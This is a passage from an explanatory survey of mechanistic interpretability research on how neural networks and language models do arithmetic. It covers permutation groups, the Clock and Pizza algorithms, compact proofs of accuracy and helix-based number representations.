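Another dispute concerns a related task, in which the network combines permutations instead of adding remainders. A permutation is a way of rearranging a set of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Permutations combined this way form what mathematicians call a group, as do remainders under addition.

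Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of one that works for any finite group. The general algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the trigonometric algorithm's formula.

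Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network trained to combine permutations of five objects. Two representations, known as sign and standard, explained 84.8% of the variance of its logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation cut the test loss by 70%. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, exactly what these two representations require. The representations a network learned varied with its random seed. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share a principle but apply it in somewhat arbitrary ways.

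Stander and colleagues studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team trained its networks under identical conditions but found circuits based on cosets. One such coset is the set of 24 permutations that move object 2 to place 5. If a network checks ab against enough of these sets, only one permutation remains possible. McCracken and colleagues think this finding refutes the claim that networks universally use the representation algorithm.

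Here, unlike with Clock and Pizza, the rival accounts concern the same kind of network trained in the same way. Comparing logits cannot show which account is right, at least for the standard representation. The trace of a permutation in that representation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. For abc⁻¹, this number is also the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. The right answer agrees with ab on all five objects and scores 4. A wrong answer agrees on at most three, since two permutations cannot differ on only one object, and scores at most 2. ab and c send object 2 to the same place exactly when they lie in the same coset of the subgroup that fixes object 2, and the same holds for the other objects. Multiplying matrices and counting shared cosets can therefore produce exactly the same scores.

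Finding the matrix ρ(ab) in the hidden layer doesn't show which account is right either. The entries of the standard matrix are weighted sums of 25 yes-or-no facts of the form "ab sends object j to place i", and each fact is membership of a coset. A linear readout will find the matrix in any layer that contains these facts, and the facts in any layer that contains the matrix. The same problem arose with two dictionaries related by an invertible matrix. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to check whether each neuron responds to particular cosets and what errors the network makes when that neuron is removed.

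In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) try to reconcile the accounts. They describe a structure they call a ρ-set circuit, after the usual symbol for a representation. They use compact proofs, which place formal bounds on a network's accuracy, to check how much their understanding explains.

### One algorithm or one description

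McCracken and colleagues propose that all of these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine the number, because 7 × 13 = 91. For instance, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers with that remainder, and only one number is in both cosets.

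A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. Instead, a neuron can respond to a set of numbers that are close together on its own circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so a neuron that responds to the answer c also responds to c + 8 and c − 8. At frequency 35, the neighbours differ by 42. Combining the two frequencies rules out most candidates, because numbers near c at one frequency are generally not near it at another. This restates the earlier calculation of the gap.

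Experiments on networks of one to four layers, under many training settings, support the proposal and give evidence of a common structure. In the first layer, each neuron's pre-ReLU input is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency, and replacing the neurons with this formula usually left accuracy intact. For some composite moduli, such as 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

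The proposal does not establish whether a network uses Clock or Pizza, though, and McCracken and colleagues don't claim that it does. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute the features. The proposal thus describes the networks at a coarser level, covering what Clock and Pizza have in common. Such a description can be correct and useful, but it can't be used to predict, for example, whether a network will be less confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

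Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They start from the same formula for a neuron's input, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If the two phases φ and φ′ are equal, this becomes

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb)

The input to neurons of this frequency then depends only on two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all pairs (a, b), these points fill a disc, whereas the Clock would produce a circle.

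Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one Pizza and one Clock, so the two groups disagree about the same weights. For the frequency they examined in each network, two dimensions held over 99% of the variance of the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc in both. They then trained hundreds of their own networks, some with constant attention and some with standard attention. In both kinds, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were nearly equal, as expected if the phases match. The distributions for the two kinds were very similar, although statistically distinguishable.

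The attention heads help explain how this is possible. Nanda and colleagues had found that each head gives the two inputs weights of about ½ + d and ½ − d, where d is a wave in a minus the same wave in b. If v_a and v_b are what the head passes on from each input, its output is

(v_a + v_b)/2 + d(v_a − v_b)

The Pizza needs the average, while the Clock needs the products of waves in a and b contained in the other term. A network with standard attention can therefore use both, and Clock and Pizza are two ends of a range. This fits Zhong and colleagues' observation that a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in the training of a standard-attention network and later faded.

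The new results are good evidence that the neurons in these Clock networks receive mostly what a Pizza would receive. But a disc in the first layer does not by itself explain the differences Zhong and colleagues measured. The difference in gradient symmetricity may not matter much. That measure concerns small changes to an embedding, and a changed embedding no longer represents any number, so an explanation that only has to cover the 59 actual numbers may not need to account for it. The difference in distance irrelevance is harder to dismiss because it was measured on actual inputs, where one network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85. The large sample also came from networks with 1,024 neurons instead of 512, and Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks tended towards the Pizza.

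Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also extend their claim of a common structure to networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. There the phases are independent, and the neurons' inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four coordinates. They count the torus and the disc as one family because the disc is a projection of the torus. But the two differ by more than a harmless symmetry, because the projection discards information and the torus networks, unlike the disc networks, respond almost equally strongly whatever the distance between a and b.

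A fairly direct way to tell Clock from Pizza would be to take a trained network with standard attention and fix both attention weights at one half, which removes the products and keeps the average. A network using Pizza should still add correctly, while one using Clock should fail. The same question arises for language models, in which researchers have also reported Clock-like addition.

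## Counting the free parameters an explanation leaves

The dispute between matrices and cosets is hard to settle partly because both explanations are informal. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning an explanation into a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy. On a small task, one can find the accuracy without any explanation by running every input. But someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work, and the work saved is a measure of how well they understand it.

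The team trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no layer of neurons and, calculated from its dimensions, 8,320 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

In this explanation, an attention head gives each number in the input a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one lower. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares. For the input 5, 20, 41, 42, the head gives 42 about 77% of its attention and 41 almost all the rest, so 42 gets the highest logit. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

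### From an explanation to a proof

A proof of this kind has two parts. The first is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network proves a lower bound for that network, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound low, but not false.

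A program that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. A program that always returns zero is quick, but zero is a useless lower bound on accuracy, which researchers call vacuous. Programs between these extremes use the explanation to skip some of the computation. They must set whatever the explanation leaves out to its most harmful value, a step Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

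Their intermediate proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would. So the program only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last (the position where the network gives its answer) and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations, and the program assumes the worst case for their order. This proves an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

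The saving grows with the length of the input. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The intermediate proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4%.

### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network if the structure the proof assumes were exactly right. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. Each part that the proof treats as a black box, turning each of n possible inputs into m numbers, contributes n × m, and the count is the sum of these contributions.

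Trying every input treats the whole network as one black box. Each of the 64⁴ inputs has 64 logits, so there are 64⁵ free parameters, or about 1.07 billion.

The intermediate proof splits the network into five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries each. They record how much the last number makes the head attend to each number, what each number adds to the logits when the head attends to it, and what the direct path adds to the logits. The other two have 64 × 4 entries each and describe the effects of position. Together, the tables have 3 × 4,096 + 2 × 256 = 12,800 entries.

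The most compact proofs also use what the network has learned. The attention table is nearly of rank one, so each entry is close to a number for its row times a number for its column. Its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so 128 numbers can approximate all 4,096 entries. The team could not simplify the copying table. Its 4,096 entries alone match the total reported for one of these proofs, once that total is rounded to a power of two.

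| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 1.07 billion | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three distinct numbers | 12,800 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rank-one attention | about 4,100 | 2 million | 31.6% |

The intermediate proof leaves more "free parameters" than the network has weights (8,320), because the count treats a black box as an arbitrary table, even when a few thousand weights generate the whole table. The count also omits the information needed to state the assumed structure and correct its errors, which a description length would include.

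Most of the reduction in computation also comes from the network's design. The first step cuts the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million, mostly through the argument about weighted averages, which applies to any transformer with one layer and no neurons, whatever it has learned. Using the learned attention pattern cuts the computation by only another factor of about 16, and it lowers the guarantee by two thirds.

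### Why short proofs are loose

Suppose an explanation has a hundred errors, each of size 0.01 and with a random sign. They mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.1. A prover who doesn't know the signs has to allow for a sum of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always answer correctly, but the proof fails.

In the trained networks, the attention table is a product of several matrices. Replacing the whole table with a rank-one table causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, more research on the mechanism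 wouldn't help.

Some of the looseness comes from the prover's technique. Suppose y lies between 0 and 10. The sum of y and 10 − y is always 10, but if we bound each term separately, the best lower bound we can guarantee is 0 + 0 = 0. The researchers often had to bound parts separately to save time, and they reduced the loss by first moving the shared variation from one part into the other. In one group of proofs, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, even though they understood the network equally well in both cases, with the same unexplained dimensionality and about the same number of operations.

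Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding give worse guarantees because they simplify more. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee improves as a network's attention table gets closer to rank one, as we would hope. For the type with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one explains about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

### A layer of neurons as an integral

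These networks had no neurons, and neurons are harder to compress because of the ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons in networks that add modulo 59 with constant attention, the setting that produces the Pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had checked what this layer of neurons computes by running every input, and Yip's team wanted to explain how the layer computes it.

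They found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency, and that its output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. Write w for 2πk/59 and φ for the neuron's input phase. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's contribution to the logit of answer c is proportional to

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating an area with thin rectangles, one per neuron, and the area has an exact formula:

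∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. This is the wave in a + b − c that the network needs. A few neurons already come close. With eight evenly spaced phases, one of which lines up exactly with the input, the sum gives 0.79 in place of ⅔, and with sixteen it gives 0.69. The real networks have 512 neurons for a handful of frequencies.

This account also gives a provable limit on the error. The curve under the integral has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its neuron's phase. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons, and the total holds for all values of a, b and c. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the proof gives an upper bound on the relative error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error is 3% to 5%. Neighbouring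 errors partly cancel, but the team knows no way to take this into account with little computation.

The team counts any bound below 100% as non-vacuous, which is generous because what it calls a naive bound is already 85%. The proof also bounds the error in only one layer and doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly. The pattern itself is common, though. Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron not dominated by a constant. The team checked these networks one frequency at a time, and the actual errors were below 10% in 82% of cases.

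Yip and colleagues also found something that complicates the choice between Clock and Pizza. In their main network the Clock formula explains 98% of the variance of the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though constant attention rules out the Clock's multiplication. The neurons turn out to carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

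When a and b are opposite on the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the term raises the right answer's score where the Pizza fails. When a and b are equal, it lowers the score. This makes the logits more even, so they look like a Clock's. The better-fitting formula therefore suggests the wrong mechanism, and the mistake can be found only by examining the neurons' weights.

### Proofs as a test between rivals

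Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows a given explanation exactly. It then calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 3 and the difference can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must be right on that input.

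For all 100 trained networks, the coset explanation guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%. It specifies the inputs for which a neuron's two incoming signals cancel, but not how large the signals are for other inputs, so the program had to use the worst case. The matrix explanation had a similar gap because it left the ReLU's computation unexplained.

Wu's team proposed a third explanation, based on sets of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. The standard representation has five such vectors, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of them. An idealised network built this way behaves the same on every pair of permutations, so running it once checks all 14,400 pairs. The resulting proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, versus 2.2 seconds for trying every input. They guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half the networks and 0% for the others.

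When the team examined the failures, it found that many of these networks really did depart from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Without the proofs, the team might have assumed that its explanation covered every network. Interventions, an earlier kind of test, had been less informative. Stander's team had used them to support the coset explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where that explanation could not be right.

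The new account is consistent with the earlier ones. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had observed in single neurons, and a neuron's input weights fit the new account if and only if they have both properties. The earlier accounts didn't explain how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why the networks learn the standard representation more often than another one of the same size. The standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

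Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for both their own explanation and the coset one, and there is no mechanical way to turn an informal explanation into a program. They accept that a more skilful translation of the coset explanation might have given a tighter bound, and so that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation.

### An attempt on a language model

Researchers had to write each earlier proof by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to produce proofs automatically using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder variant in which one set of latents reconstructs the activations of many layers. The team applied it to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories.

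The proof would bound the error layer by layer. At each layer, the maximum error is the previous maximum multiplied by the most that the layer can stretch a distance, plus any new error from the crosscoder. If every layer could triple distances, an error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 four layers later. The bounds are vacuous for the whole model, but not within a single layer of neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi described scaling to much larger models as an open problem in 2025. They consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, though Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.

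Much of the new error arises because several latents act on the same neuron, and the ReLU's response to their sum is not the sum of its responses to each. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent supplies on average 30% of the latents' total contribution to a neuron's input. The team raised this share to 60% by adding a penalty during training, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The language model stayed the same, so the two crosscoders describe the same activations about equally well, and the one trained with the penalty is easier to use in a proof. That is a practical reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the language model divides its computation that way.

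### What the scores can decide

Two incompatible explanations can get the same score. If the attention table had rank two, it would be the product of a 64 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 64 matrix. As with a dictionary, an invertible matrix R could then mix the two features without changing the product. Both versions would need 256 numbers and the same number of operations, and they would give the same bound. With rank one, R is a single number and can only rescale. The networks that pick the largest number have a unique main attention pattern because the table is so close to rank one, not because a short proof exists.

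Proof length is only a rough measure of understanding. It separates proofs that try every input from all the others, but among the short proofs, length and unexplained dimensionality can rank them differently. Simplifying the attention table in one short proof roughly halved the unexplained dimensionality but raised the estimated number of operations from about 2²¹ to 2²². A short proof with a high guarantee is good evidence that the structure it relies on is present in the weights, provided the proof isn't short because of the architecture alone. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the prover may have bounded the errors too crudely.

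Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine. This would account for the many small errors that cancel in practice. But the result would no longer be a guarantee, and researchers would have to justify assuming that the errors are unrelated.

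## Numbers in language models fitted by a helix

The circles from modular addition also appear in language models, which learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 problems a + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models read each number from 0 to 99 as a single token, so the input does not split 47 into a 4 and a 7.

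### The formula

As a rises from 0 to 99, GPT-J's activations on that token move roughly along a straight line. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, also shows peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit, and one of period 2 only on whether the number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the line and the waves:

h(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

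Here h(a) is the activation vector at a given layer, and C is a matrix with one column for each entry of B(a). With a single period, the points trace an ordinary helix, which circles as it advances. The full version has periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers included 100 because the wave with that period was large and because we write numbers in base 10.

The peak at period 2 appears when the researchers transform 360 consecutive numbers but vanishes with 361, because a transform of odd length has no wave with a period of exactly 2. They still kept the period because it proved useful in later tests.

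The fitting procedure first reduces the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It then finds the coefficients by linear regression and maps them back to the model's full activation space. The models read from left to right, so the activations on a cannot depend on b. The 10,000 problems therefore give only 100 distinct vectors per layer, and a criterion like BIC should use 100 as the number of data points, not 10,000.

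### Nine functions or 36,864 numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the helix as having nine parameters, one for the line and two for each period. These are basis functions, each of which needs its own direction in activation space. GPT-J has 4,096 activations per layer, so the matrix of these directions, C, has 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 entries. The 100 vectors the helix describes contain 409,600 numbers, about eleven times as many.

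Nine principal components would also need nine directions, plus nine coordinates for each of the 100 numbers, or 900 coordinates in all. The helix does not explain the directions either, but it replaces the 900 coordinates with a formula and four periods.

One of the nine functions is zero at every whole number. The published basis has both a cosine and a sine for every period, including 2, and the sine with period 2 is sin(2πa/2) = sin(πa). The 4,096 entries in its column of C can therefore take any values without changing the fit, so no amount of data on whole numbers could determine them. That leaves eight functions that affect the fit and 32,768 determined coefficients.

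Kantamneni and Tegmark report that this column is negligibly small, probably because standard regression software returns the smallest coefficients when the data don't determine them. Like the interchangeable frequencies modulo 7, this ambiguity is harmless if the formula only has to cover whole numbers.

The data determine both the line and the sine of period 100, but separate them less sharply. Their correlation between 0 and 99 is −0.78, so either one accounts for about 61% of the other's variance. The share of the representation that is "linear" is therefore less certain than the fit of the whole formula.

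### Putting the fitted values back

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem such as a + b. They then replaced the activations on the changed number with the formula's values for the original number. If the formula captures the information the model uses, this should raise the logit of the original answer about as much as inserting the original number's real activations does.

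They compared the helix with the same waves without the line, with nine principal components, and with a ninth-degree polynomial. These are the average rises for GPT-J, each at its best layer:

| Task | Real activations | Helix | Waves only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
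| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the full effect and the nine principal components restore 73%. These components reconstruct the activations with the least squared error possible for any nine directions. A comparison based only on reconstruction error would therefore have favoured the principal components, even though the helix keeps more of what the model uses to add.

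The helix still beat the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix's few dimensions from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. The researchers plot the scores for Pythia and Llama instead of listing them, and the helix and the waves beat the other fits at most sizes.

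On three of the other tasks, however, the principal components do better than the helix. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix restores only 66% of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition but may represent numbers in additional ways for other tasks.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also suggests why a model might use circles rather than a line to represent numbers. A line fitted GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on a line that small errors lead to a wrong answer, but on a circle of period 10 they are 36 degrees apart.

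### From two helices to their sum

GPT-J has to produce its answer at the last token, the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the same formula there, with a + b in place of a. At some layers, this helix restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. They take this as evidence that the model uses the Clock algorithm, which adds angles.

In their account, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. Twenty of the 448 attention heads together have about 84% of the effect of all the heads. Eleven mainly carry a and b, five carry the sum, and four carry both.

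GPT-J can solve 80% of the problems with only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, when the rest are held at their average values. The researchers fitted each of these neurons' inputs with a line and four waves in each of a, b and a + b. Each line has a slope, and each wave has a height and a shift, which makes 27 numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 in total. With the fitted inputs, the model keeps roughly 75% of the performance it has with the real ones.

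Some of these 27 numbers are undetermined too. Raising the slopes for a and b by one and lowering the slope for a + b by one does not change the fit. For period 2, only the product c·cos(πd) matters at whole numbers, so a wave of height 1 with no shift is identical there to one of height 2 shifted by ⅓. This matters more than the idle column, because Kantamneni and Tegmark use the heights to judge whether a neuron responds to a and b or to their sum. Their conclusion probably holds because it rests on averages over many neurons and all four periods, but the heights for period 2 should not count towards it.

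The tests do not establish that the models use the Clock algorithm in particular. The Pizza algorithm also produces a wave in a + b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the step that multiplies the waves. One could check whether the signal depends on a − b, as Zhong and colleagues did in small networks. At period 10, a Pizza's wave would vanish for a = 3 and b = 8, but a Clock's would not. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses, and they think this likely for Llama, where the helix for a + b had a weaker effect.

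### A circle for every digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models represent each digit of a number on a separate circle. They trained linear readouts, called probes, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to find each digit's position on its circle. In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits of 91% of test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, the figure was below 20%. Reading the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions worked less than 1% of the time.

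For the last digit, the digit circle is the same as the helix's circle of period 10. The two accounts differ on the tens digit. On the digit circle for tens, 40 and 49 are both at 144 degrees, and 50 is at 180. On the helix's circle of period 100, 40 is at 144 degrees, 49 is at 176.4, and 50 is at 180.

The probes can't distinguish the smooth circle from the digit circle. If we turn the smooth circle back by 16.2 degrees, the numbers from 40 to 49 all lie within 16.2 degrees of the position for a tens digit of 4. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest one always gives the right digit. The smooth circle also accounts for about 97% of the variance of the digit circle.

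Levy and Geva also flipped the tens-digit part of an activation to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. But half a turn on a circle of period 100 also changes 75 into 25, so both accounts predict the same result. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the other digits, against less than 1% for an intervention along a line. The circles therefore affect the model's output, but Levy and Geva accept that other representations may exist alongside them.

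One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's checks mildly favours a smooth circle over one based only on the tens digit. They fitted a helix of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, and found that 93 fell between 89 and 95. A circle based only on the tens digit would put 93 and 95 in the same place.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead looks for digits in the computation and reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. The groups barely overlap when the threshold for membership is 0.7 or higher, but the thresholds that worked best for units and tens were 0.5 and 0.6. The evidence for separate groups therefore comes partly from stricter thresholds than the ones that best explain the model.

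### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those answers. This account sounds incompatible with the helix. A difference in models can't explain the disagreement, because they studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well as two Llama 3 models.

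In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for arithmetic with a given operation. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons matched to one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems.

Much of this is compatible with the helix, because a rule about numbers can also be a sum of waves. Let x = a − 6. The rule "a ends in 6" is exactly

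(1/10) [1 + 2cos(2πx/10) + 2cos(2πx/5) + 2cos(6πx/10) + 2cos(4πx/5) + cos(πx)]

which is 1 when a ends in 6 and 0 otherwise. The helix has the waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, but not the other two. With only those three and the constant, the sum is 0.6 for numbers ending in 6 and at most 0.22 for all others. A neuron that reads the helix and is active only above, say, 0.4 will follow the rule perfectly. The helix describes what such a neuron reads, and the heuristic describes when it is active.

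The accounts still differ on how the neurons work together. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, early neurons jointly build a representation of the sum that later neurons read, whereas in Nikankin and colleagues' account, the rules contribute to the answer independently. Switching off neurons can't distinguish the two, since both predict that losing the "ends in 6" neurons will reduce accuracy most on those problems. The patching results for a + b favour a shared representation, at least in GPT-J. A more direct comparison would replace the same neurons with each description in turn, using the same number of parameters, and measure the model's accuracy.

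The heuristics cover more arithmetic than the helix, which does poorly on some tasks that involve multiplication or division. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations, but they defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons' activations, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same classification to three Llama 3 models and finds that neurons mostly keep their type whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code.

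### Fourier features and circuit tracing

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, gives the account closest to the helix. It also describes numbers as sums of waves, but assigns different roles to neurons and attention. In this account, neurons mainly use waves with long periods to estimate the size of the answer, while attention uses waves with short periods for properties such as whether the answer is even. In GPT-J, by contrast, neurons do most of the computation at all periods. Zhou's team analysed a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arithmetic, so the two findings may both be right.

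Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's neurons with a trained substitute that is easier to interpret, then traces how the substitute's features affect one another on a given prompt. A review of the Haiku paper describes a feature that acts like an entry in a lookup table: it is active when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. According to another summary, *Paper of the Day*, other features represent the sum within an exact or approximate range. For 36 + 59, an approximate sum of 92 and a last digit of 5 would be enough to give 95.

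This combination of rough size and exact last digit resembles the slow and fast waves, but the two descriptions are compact in different ways. A full table for last digits needs 100 entries, but only one applies to a given problem. A circle of period 10 needs only two dimensions, but almost every number uses both. A method that looks for sparse features will tend to find the table even if the model computes with the circle. The tables and the helix may therefore describe similar computations, but we can't infer this from results on different models.

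### What the 2026 studies add

A peak in a Fourier transform is weak evidence that a model can use the corresponding wave. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. The peaks appear even in a list of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved.

A peak is provably necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to read a number's remainder. For period 10, the peak reflects how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. The probe's success also depends on how widely numbers with the same last digit are scattered around their average. If the scatter is large enough, the ten groups overlap and the probe can fail even though the peak remains.

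A model's spectrum can have a strong peak at period 10 even when probes cannot recover the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer. They scored at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's spectrum had a larger peak at period 10. The spectrum that suggested the helix is therefore poor evidence for it, and the case for the helix depends on the patching experiments.

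*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which the evidence of a Clock was weakest. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Accuracy falls from 95% to 24% without these neurons, and is 86% when they are the only ones active in that layer. The explanation involves few neurons but many parameters, since each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, or about 344,000 weights for all 28.

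The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to its own circle. Periods 20 and 50 are missing from Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector pointing to the sum's position on the circle. Single neurons can look like heuristics, such as the two that respond to even and odd sums, but the neurons together produce a shared representation.

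The strongest evidence for this comes from calendar questions. When asked what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts this to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never output a month. We would not expect this result if the model used a set of unrelated rules for each task.

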